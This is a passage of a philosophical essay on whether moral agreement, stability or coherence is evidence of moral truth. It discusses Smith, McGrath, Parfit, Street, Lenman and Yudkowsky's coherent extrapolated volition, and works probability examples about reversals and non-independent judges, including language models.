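Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied attitudes to violence among white Americans. Southerners were more likely than Northerners to say that a man was "extremely justified" in responding violently to an insult. The researchers also sent employers job applications from fictitious men with criminal records. One applicant had accidentally killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Another had stolen a car when his family was in desperate need. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the first applicant than to the second, while Northern employers treated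 the two alike.

In the other example, Chinese and American students read about officials who framed an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the rioters were to blame for the man's punishment. The two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether the riot would cause suffering. The case was invented, so neither group had anything to gain or lose from the outcome.

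Doris and his colleagues infer that more information and greater impartiality would not have removed these disagreements. Fitzpatrick replies that the participants had probably not reflected much. According to the psychological theory he uses, which Stich himself helped develop, people absorb their community's norms without noticing and then apply them quickly and automatically. Many realists think people discover moral truths by reaching reflective equilibrium, a process that only starts with quick intuitions. A disagreement between intuitions therefore doesn't show that this process would fail to resolve it.

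This reply is fair, but it also weakens Smith's case. If the views of people who haven't reflected are no evidence about whether they would agree under ideal reflection, then Smith can't cite their current agreement as support. Most people who now condemn slavery also absorbed that view from their community. Fitzpatrick's reply gives no positive reason to expect agreement either. In computer simulations, agents who followed a version of reflective equilibrium often ended up with different views.

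Brian Leiter therefore thinks that disagreement among philosophers is the more serious problem for realists. Philosophers know one another's arguments and have spent years on them, yet Kantians and utilitarians still disagree about what makes acts right. Realists can reply that even philosophers have biases and limited time. But the more often they give this kind of answer, the less any actual disagreement could count against their prediction that people would agree under ideal reflection.

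### Moral truth without agreement

Realists could avoid this problem by giving up the prediction. In *Moral Realism without Convergence* (2010), Sarah McGrath argues that we have no reason to think moral realism implies that rational and informed people would agree. She holds that realists are committed only to trivial claims about convergence.

Whether it is trivial to claim that fully informed people would agree about morality depends on what "fully informed" means. If it includes knowing every moral truth, they agree by definition. If it includes only non-moral facts, their agreement is a substantial prediction, and it is hard to see why realism should imply it. The man described earlier, who judges that killing at random is morally required, could know all of physics and psychology, reason without contradiction and still keep his view. A realist can say that he is mistaken, because she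 holds that moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks.

McGrath and Smith would therefore draw different conclusions if perfectly rational and informed people still disagreed about everything. Smith's definition would then imply that there are no moral reasons. On McGrath's view, there could still be moral truths, and some of these people would have missed them.

But if ideal inquirers could miss the truth, it is less clear how ordinary people could find it. Enoch calls moral facts that nobody could discover "a very small comfort" for the realist. In response, a realist can claim only that people can know some moral truths in good conditions, which allows for a lot of disagreement about the rest.

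Another difficulty concerns meaning. *Normative realism* asks how realists can explain that two people are talking about the same property if they would disagree about it even under ideal conditions. Suppose two communities apply the word "wrong" to very different acts, and no amount of reflection would change this. They might disagree about what is wrong, or they might mean different things by the word, as when an American and an Englishman use "football" for different games. Enoch accepts that realists need a theory of what moral words refer to, but says they would need one even if everyone agreed.

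Some philosophers who don't call themselves realists also think that moral truth doesn't depend on agreement. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends "divergentism", which holds that some moral beliefs are true even though people might still disagree under ideal conditions. It rejects the relativist idea that each side is right by its own standards.

### Three theories and one set of verdicts

Parfit tried to defend realism by showing that the disagreement among philosophers is smaller than it looks. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival theories support the same principles. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, summarises the argument as follows:

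- Kantians should follow the principles that everyone could rationally want everyone to accept.
- Everyone has strong enough reasons to want the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best. These are the principles of rule consequentialism, which judges rules by their results.
- Nobody could reasonably reject those principles, so contractualists, who base morality on what people could agree to, should accept them too.

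Parfit concluded that the three groups of philosophers are "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

Parfit's argument depends heavily on its second step, which assumes that a person's reasons to care about her own life or her family are never strong enough to make it irrational for her to want what is best for everyone. Many critics reject this. Defenders of each of the three traditions also complained that Parfit had misrepresented their theory to make it fit. And his argument doesn't secure agreement from consequentialists who judge each act by its own results, because they have no reason to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good.

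Baumann grants that the theories might give the same verdicts but objects that they would still disagree about why those verdicts are correct. For example, all three might forbid framing an innocent man to stop a riot. The consequentialist would say this is wrong because a rule permitting it would have bad results, the Kantian because nobody could rationally want everyone to act on such a rule, and the contractualist because someone could reasonably reject the rule. Each claims to have found what ultimately makes the act wrong, so at most one can be right.

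A similar problem in the philosophy of science is underdetermination, where incompatible theories fit all the evidence equally well. In Copernicus's time, for example, astronomers could not tell from their observations whether the Earth or the Sun was at the centre. Baumann applies an argument against scientific realism to ethics. He argues that if several moral theories fit all the verdicts equally well, we have no more reason to believe one than another. Since they can't all be true, we should not regard any of them as true.

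The objection damages the theories more than the verdicts. Baumann borrows the example of someone waiting for a train who can be certain that it is late without knowing whether the cause is engine trouble, a staff shortage or a failed signal. Similarly, we could be confident that framing the innocent man is wrong without knowing which theory explains why. The comparison is imperfect because the traveller can see that the train hasn't arrived, whereas our confidence in a moral verdict may partly depend on having an explanation for it. Still, Parfit could give up the claim that the theories no longer conflict and maintain that their verdicts agree.

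### Whether more reflection would bring people together

Parfit's argument is about what theories imply, but people might not accept those implications or act on them. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power, in reasonably good conditions, would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to bring about such a future. They think this is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true.

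Some philosophers expect that, if moral realism is true, the correct moral view will strike most people as strange or even alien. On one theory of moral belief, anyone who believes an act is wrong is thereby motivated to avoid it. People might then prefer not to learn moral truths that would be burdensome to follow, as some now avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity. On the rival theory, moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate, so everyone could learn the truth and ignore it.

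If realism is false, motivation is less of a problem, but agreement is harder to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on the view that what is right for each person to do depends on what an idealised version of that person would prefer. There is then no objectively correct way to idealise people, so one person may reflect by trusting her intuitions about cases, and another by giving them up for a simpler theory. Even if both became utilitarians who cared only about pleasure, they would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently.

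Moorhouse and MacAskill don't find present moral agreement reassuring, because most moral views favour health and wealth as means to almost any aim. Once people have plenty of both, they may find that their ultimate aims conflict. Someone who values only pleasure might want to turn lives into undifferentiated bliss, which would horrify someone who wants people to have projects and satisfy their preferences. Differences that have little effect now could become very large as people pursue their aims further.

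The walking comparison illustrates how people could diverge but isn't evidence that they would, because it assumes that reflection changes people's views in partly random directions. If reflection mostly corrects mistakes, further thought could bring their views back together, like walkers who start with bad maps of the same route and gradually improve them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also set a very demanding standard for agreement. They believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even a small remaining disagreement could make one person's ideal future nearly worthless to another. People could agree on most questions of everyday morality, including that slavery and torture are wrong, and still fail to meet this standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore put more hope in bargains between people with different values than in full agreement.

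Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, has narrower doubts. He sees strong reasons to expect lasting disagreement about what is ultimately valuable and about population ethics, which asks, for example, whether it is good to create additional happy people. He also thinks many realists expect convergence because they already call themselves realists, when they should find reasons to expect it before calling themselves that. McGrath would reject this advice because she thinks realism doesn't depend on convergence, but it applies to realists who follow Smith.

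### Yudkowsky's proposal for AI

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using ideal agreement to set the goal of a very powerful AI. He thought that programmers should not simply write in their own moral views, which might be as mistaken as those of the ancient Greeks. Instead, the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act on the wishes they would share. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition".

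The proposal doesn't require moral realism, and it needs less agreement than Smith's definition does. Smith's fully rational people could come from any background, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would consider only human beings, who have similar emotions and needs. Human beings also wouldn't have to agree about everything, because the AI wouldn't act on questions where their wishes conflicted. But if their wishes conflicted on most of the important questions, the AI would have little to act on.

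The result could also depend on how the AI modelled people's reflection. If someone would reach one view by starting from their intuitions and another by starting from general principles, the programmers would have to decide which view counted as what that person would want. People might also reject the result even if the AI had predicted it correctly. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would find their ideally reflective selves undesirably alien and would not want to follow the advice of those selves.

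### What evidence could bear on ideal reflection

No experiment can test ideal reflection directly, because nobody can learn every relevant fact or think for an unlimited time. Researchers would also need to know what counts as an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree, for instance, about whether emotion distorts moral judgement or sometimes improves it. Fitzpatrick mentions a related difficulty for realists. If they make the ideal conditions too demanding, no human could meet them, but if they relax the conditions, it becomes more obvious that people who meet them would still disagree.

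Researchers can, however, remove one obstacle at a time and see how much disagreement remains. They could give supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same evidence about its effects, check that both sides accept it and then ask for their verdicts again. They could ask Chinese and American students to spend several months studying the arguments about framing an innocent man, in separate groups so that neither could pressure the other. Smith's prediction would become more plausible if disagreement kept shrinking as people became better informed and reflected more, and less plausible if it stopped shrinking while they were still far apart. Even then, a defender could always say that more reflection would have helped.

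The existing experiments, such as those that gave philosophers an extra minute to reflect or taught students about eating meat, are too short to show such a trend.

Disagreement among philosophers is better evidence of what long reflection leads to, and philosophers may disagree less than Leiter's argument suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some studies have found clear majority positions in several debates in applied ethics. But philosophers read much of the same literature and learn from one another, so a majority among them could result from a shared education. Similar majorities among philosophers from traditions that had developed separately would be stronger evidence that reflection leads to agreement.

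Historians could test Smith's claim about the past by looking for people who changed their moral views after hearing a particular argument, against their own interests and before anyone pressured them. A slave owner who freed his slaves at great cost, in a society that still approved of slavery, would support the claim better than a country that abolished slavery to avoid trouble with the British navy.

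## Whether stability or agreement is evidence of correctness

Nobody can reflect under ideal conditions, so people who want to know whether a moral judgement is correct have to rely on what they can observe, such as whether they keep making it, whether it fits their other views and whether other people share it. How much evidence these checks provide depends partly on whether moral questions have correct answers that people could miss, as moral realists believe.

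### What reversals rule out

Imagine that a group of people answer a yes-no moral question that has one correct answer, and answer it again a week later. Anyone who reverses her verdict is right on exactly one of the two occasions. Anyone who keeps it is right both times or wrong both times. If r is the share of people who reverse their verdicts, the group's average accuracy is highest when everyone else is right both times:

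highest possible accuracy = (1 − r) × 1 + r × 0.5 = 1 − r/2

With the 14% reversal rate for sacrificial dilemmas, average accuracy can be at most 93%. A further 11% of ratings in that study moved onto or off the midpoint, which meant "neither". The ratings before and after such a move can't both be correct verdicts, so counting these moves lowers the limit to 87.5%.

Actual accuracy can be well below this limit. People who decided by tossing a coin each week would reverse half their verdicts, which gives a limit of 75%, but they would be right only half the time. Still, a 14% reversal rate doesn't refute moral intuitionists, who hold that people can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. It allows for intuitions that are right up to 93% of the time, which would be reliable enough for many purposes, though perhaps not for life-and-death decisions.

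The rate of reversals doesn't set a useful lower limit on accuracy. If everyone who kept their verdict was wrong, average accuracy would be 7%. When nobody reverses, accuracy can be anything from 0 to 100%, so verdicts can be completely stable and all wrong.

Making a judge more stable can make her less accurate. A judge who gives her usual verdict on a question 92% of the time will give different verdicts on two occasions about 15% of the time. If she answers three times and takes the majority, she will give her usual verdict 98% of the time. This raises her accuracy from 92% to 98% on questions where her usual verdict is right, but lowers it from 8% to 2% where it is wrong. It is therefore unsurprising that training a small language model to be more consistent didn't improve its moral judgement.

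The same formula applies to two judges, with r as the share of cases on which they disagree. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed on about 46% of the Reddit dilemmas they judged before debating. If each dilemma had one correct verdict, the two models' average accuracy was at most about 77%. The limit is probably higher for ordinary cases, which are less divisive.

### Coherent views from bad starting points

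Inconsistent views can't all be true, so a contradiction, like a reversal, proves that there is an error somewhere. Removing the contradictions doesn't as clearly bring anyone closer to the truth. In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that people can follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still end up with unreasonable views. A man who judges that killing at random is morally required could make all his other views agree with that conviction, but the conviction would still be unreasonable.

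Lenman (2015) argues in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology* that relying on reflective equilibrium is awkward for moral realists. The method can lead to the truth only if people have some independent reason to trust the judgements they start with. But then they must have another way of finding out about morality, and it is unclear how much reflective equilibrium adds to it.

One response is to let people start only from judgements that are already justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the method reject this because they think people should work out what counts as justified during the process, not before it. Knight once assumed a milder rule that excluded only judgements with errors of logic or fact, but he now doubts both versions. He points out that people may have little evidence even for judgements they hold firmly. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022)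 also argue in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* that people don't need to filter their judgements before they begin.

Rawls suggests that people set aside hesitant judgements, but this filtering can also make matters worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a person with far-right views who feels some attraction to equality and liberty but has little confidence in that attraction. Filtering would remove the judgements that might have led this person to better views.

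Catherine Elgin proposes a more modest requirement, that some starting judgements have a little credibility of their own. People can override these judgements but should not give them up without reason. Without them, a set of views might fit together only because someone had ignored everything that didn't fit. This helps explain how coherence could support a view, but it doesn't fully answer Kelly and McGrath, because if simply holding a conviction gives it some credibility, the random killer's conviction has some too.

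Other defenders appeal to wide reflective equilibrium, in which a person's moral views must also fit theories about subjects such as psychology, free will and the nature of persons. Norman Daniels adds that these theories need support from sources other than the moral judgements they are meant to back up.

Suppose a woman thinks that nobody should be very badly off. She defends this by saying that people should be badly off only through their own choices, and that nobody is really responsible for their choices. If she believes the second claim because of what she has learned about the brain, her argument supports her original judgement. If she believes it only because she can't accept anyone being very badly off, her argument is circular.

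Daniels's requirement makes it harder to defend a monstrous conviction with invented theories. The random killer would have to consider independent evidence about how he came to hold his conviction, which might make him doubt it. But he could accept a psychologist's full account of his childhood and still keep his view.

Coherence is also an unreliable guide when the starting judgements do have some credibility. Imagine that three judges each assess a different claim, and each endorses the claim in front of her. Compare two sets of three claims, each of which had a 10% chance of being entirely true before anyone judged it:

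- In the close-knit set, the claims mostly stand or fall together. There was a 70% chance that all three were false and a 20% chance that exactly one was.
- In the loose set, there was a 90% chance that exactly two were false.

The close-knit set is more coherent in the ordinary sense. The chance that all three claims are true, once all three judges have endorsed them, depends on how good the judges are:

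| How often each judge is right | Close-knit set | Loose set |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 23% | 20% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% |

Judges who are right half the time are only guessing, so their endorsements are no evidence for the claims, however well the claims fit together. If the judges are slightly better than that, a set of claims that fit together closely is more likely to be true than a looser set. If they are very good, the looser set is more likely to be true, because at least two judges would have to be wrong for a false claim to get through, while a single mistake could be enough in the close-knit set.

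The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Erik Olsson in 2005, proved that however coherence is measured, the more coherent of two sets of claims is not always more likely to be true, even if the sources are independent and equally reliable. A tidy moral theory may still be preferable for other reasons, such as being easier to apply. But someone who revises a firm verdict to make her theory tidier can't assume that she has moved closer to the truth.

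The three judges in the example also reach their verdicts independently. One person's moral judgements all come from the same upbringing and temperament, so their consistency is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

### Five judges or one

Independence matters just as much when different people agree. Suppose an act is as likely to be wrong as not, so the odds are 1 to 1, and a judge who is right 60% of the time says that it is wrong. She would say this 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, so her verdict multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If five independent judges all say that the act is wrong, the odds become:

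1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1

Suppose two answers to a moral question are equally likely to be correct, and each of five judges has a 60% chance of choosing the correct one. If the judges decide independently and all agree, the probability that they are right is about 88%. But if four of them simply repeat the fifth, their verdicts add no evidence, and the probability is still 60%.

Judges can learn from each other and still count as partly independent. If a student accepts her teacher's argument after checking it, and would have rejected a bad one, her agreement adds some evidence that the argument is correct, but it adds none if she would have repeated anything the teacher said.

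Even a small chance of copying makes agreement much less informative. If there is a 10% chance that all five judges got their verdict from one source, their agreement makes it only about 73% likely that the act is wrong. Five independent judges of this quality would be unanimous only about 9% of the time, whereas five copies always would be, so unanimity raises the chance that they are copies from 10% to 56%. Unanimity on a hard question is therefore partly evidence of a common source.

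Agreement is also misleading when the judges are worse than chance. If a prejudice makes each of them right only 40% of the time, and they are otherwise independent, five matching verdicts have only a 12% chance of being right.

People brought up in the same village, with the same religion and the same interests, are far from independent judges, so their agreement that divorce is wrong is weak evidence that it is. The same verdict from people with different traditions, some of whom would gain from rejecting it, would be better evidence. This matters for Smith's thesis that people have converged on moral truths, because countries that abolished slavery under British pressure shouldn't count as independent judges. Thomas Kelly gives an extreme example, in which a tyrant kills everyone who would have disagreed. The survivors' agreement is no better as evidence than it was before the killings.

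Language models raise the same problem if they share training data or tuning. If five models condemn an act, nobody knows how many independent judgements that represents. Researchers could estimate this by testing how often the models make the same mistakes on factual questions. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of yes-no questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 16% of the questions, and they would be right 69% of the time when they agreed. If both were wrong on 35% of the questions, they would be right only 61% of the time when they agreed, which is barely better than one model alone. The test would be only a rough guide, because moral questions have no agreed answers to check against, and models that share factual errors might not share moral ones to the same extent.

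Disagreement is also evidence about how reliable people's moral judgements are. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, mentions an eighteenth-century public execution at which a crowd cheered while a man was tortured to death. A moral realist who condemns the crowd has to say that whole societies have been wrong about important moral questions. She may explain their errors by self-interest, manipulation and wishful thinking, as Enoch does. But if these distort everyone's moral beliefs, they distort hers too. Smyth argues that she must explain why her own beliefs come from a more trustworthy source, since otherwise she would be right only by luck. He also doubts that she can usually do this by citing the others' ignorance of non-moral facts.

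Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from disagreement. On a view called conciliationism, anyone who learns that an equally capable and well-informed person disagrees with her should suspend judgement or become much less confident. This would affect most controversial moral beliefs. Sampson, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, replies that capable philosophers disagree about conciliationism too, so by its own standard they shouldn't be confident that it is true. David Christensen, who defends the view, accepts this.

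Sampson's reply doesn't remove the need for the explanation Smyth asks for. Whatever the right response to disagreement in general, it is reasonable to doubt a belief after learning that something distorted it, though some philosophers dispute this. The reply also doesn't affect the limit on accuracy, which follows from arithmetic alone.

### Evolution as a common source

Nearly everyone agrees that parents should look after their children. In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection would have produced judgements like this whether or not they were true. Ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants than those who didn't, and people today have inherited their inclinations. If she is right, the billions of people who agree about children may not have reached that view independently or in response to moral truth, so their agreement would be weak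 evidence that it is correct.

Arguments of this type, called debunking arguments, try to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. Street presents realists with a dilemma. If they say that natural selection had no connection with moral truth, then selection pushed people towards whatever helped their ancestors to reproduce, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if this were also what is right.

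Alternatively, realists could say that selection favoured people who recognised moral truths. Street considers this a poor explanation, because caring for children spreads a parent's genes whether or not it is morally required. By contrast, an ancestor who saw a leopard and ran away survived because there really was a leopard, so the truth of her belief helps explain her survival.

Reasoning might correct what evolution got wrong, but Street points out that people can assess a moral judgement only by using other moral judgements, which evolution has also influenced. But her argument applies more to some judgements than others. Human genes have hardly changed since the time when most societies accepted slavery, so natural selection alone can't explain why most people now condemn it.

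Enoch gave a realist reply in his 2011 book *Taking Morality Seriously*. He accepts that evolution shaped people's values, but suggests that survival is generally good. If so, natural selection led people to value things that promote something good, and their values will roughly match the moral truth. The match would then not be a coincidence, even though neither the values nor the moral truth caused the other.

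Enoch relies on the judgement that survival is good, which is one of the judgements in question. Intelligent creatures that had evolved to eat their young could likewise argue that eating one's young is good and that evolution had fortunately led them to value it. Enoch can answer that people can't defend any basic source of belief without relying on it. For example, nobody can check that eyesight is reliable without looking at something. This fairly answers anyone who demands a proof that assumes nothing. But his reply mainly shows that people who already trust their moral judgements can consistently go on doing so. It doesn't give those judgements the independent support that Daniels asks for.

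### Settled views without independent moral truths

Street's own solution is to give up the assumption that moral truths are independent of what people value. Under her version of constructivism, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from the values they already hold. On this view, there is no independent truth for evolution to have led people away from.

Lenman also rejects independent moral truths, and thinks moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs about the world. He sees moral inquiry as an attempt to find rules that people can all accept and justify to each other, which makes it more like politics than science. Kelly and McGrath's objection is much weaker on this view. People's starting judgements only have to be ones they really hold, not accurate reports of anything, because the purpose is to work out how these people can live together.

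On Lenman's view, moral truth is what survives reflection, so stability is more than evidence of correctness. He does not think that judgements survive because they are true. The reflection has to include learning where a judgement came from. Most people can learn why mammals evolved to love their offspring and still care about children just as much. But Lenman imagines someone who disapproves of cycling to work only because a hypnotist has made him feel disgust at the word "often". He would presumably drop the judgement once he found out.

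Giving the same answer in every survey is therefore not enough, because people may never have examined it. A better test for Lenman's purposes would be to show people where their verdicts changed, explain how the order of the cases might have influenced them, and ask which verdict they stand by on reflection. Some people might still have no settled answer. A realist would say that they had failed to find the truth, while an anti-realist could say that there was not yet a correct answer for them.

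Lenman treats agreement as the aim of moral inquiry and a shared history as where people have to start, whereas a realist would consider agreement weaker evidence if people shared an upbringing. It still matters how people reach agreement, and Lenman considers the worry that without independent truths, moral inquiry would be no better than the psychology of a mob.

He answers that good ways of forming moral judgements differ from bad ones in responding to things that matter. Trial by combat is a bad way to settle a dispute because strength has nothing to do with who wronged whom. If a boy stops bullying a classmate because he has begun to notice the classmate's distress, he has improved, since he now pays attention to something that matters.

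Lenman admits that deciding what is important is itself a moral judgement, so he has no neutral test to offer. He also denies that coherence matters most. If it did, people might sensibly choose to become everything they now loathe, as long as their new values fitted together better.

The random killer is still a difficulty, because his conviction might survive everything he learns about himself, and he might endorse it completely. Lenman can condemn him by standards that almost everyone else accepts, but can't say that he has missed an independent fact. Street similarly accepts that a perfectly coherent person who valued torture above everything else would have reason to torture. Many people will find this hard to believe, and it is one of the better reasons to prefer realism. But a realist can't prove the killer wrong by pointing to the stability or coherence of her own views, because his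 could be just as stable and coherent.
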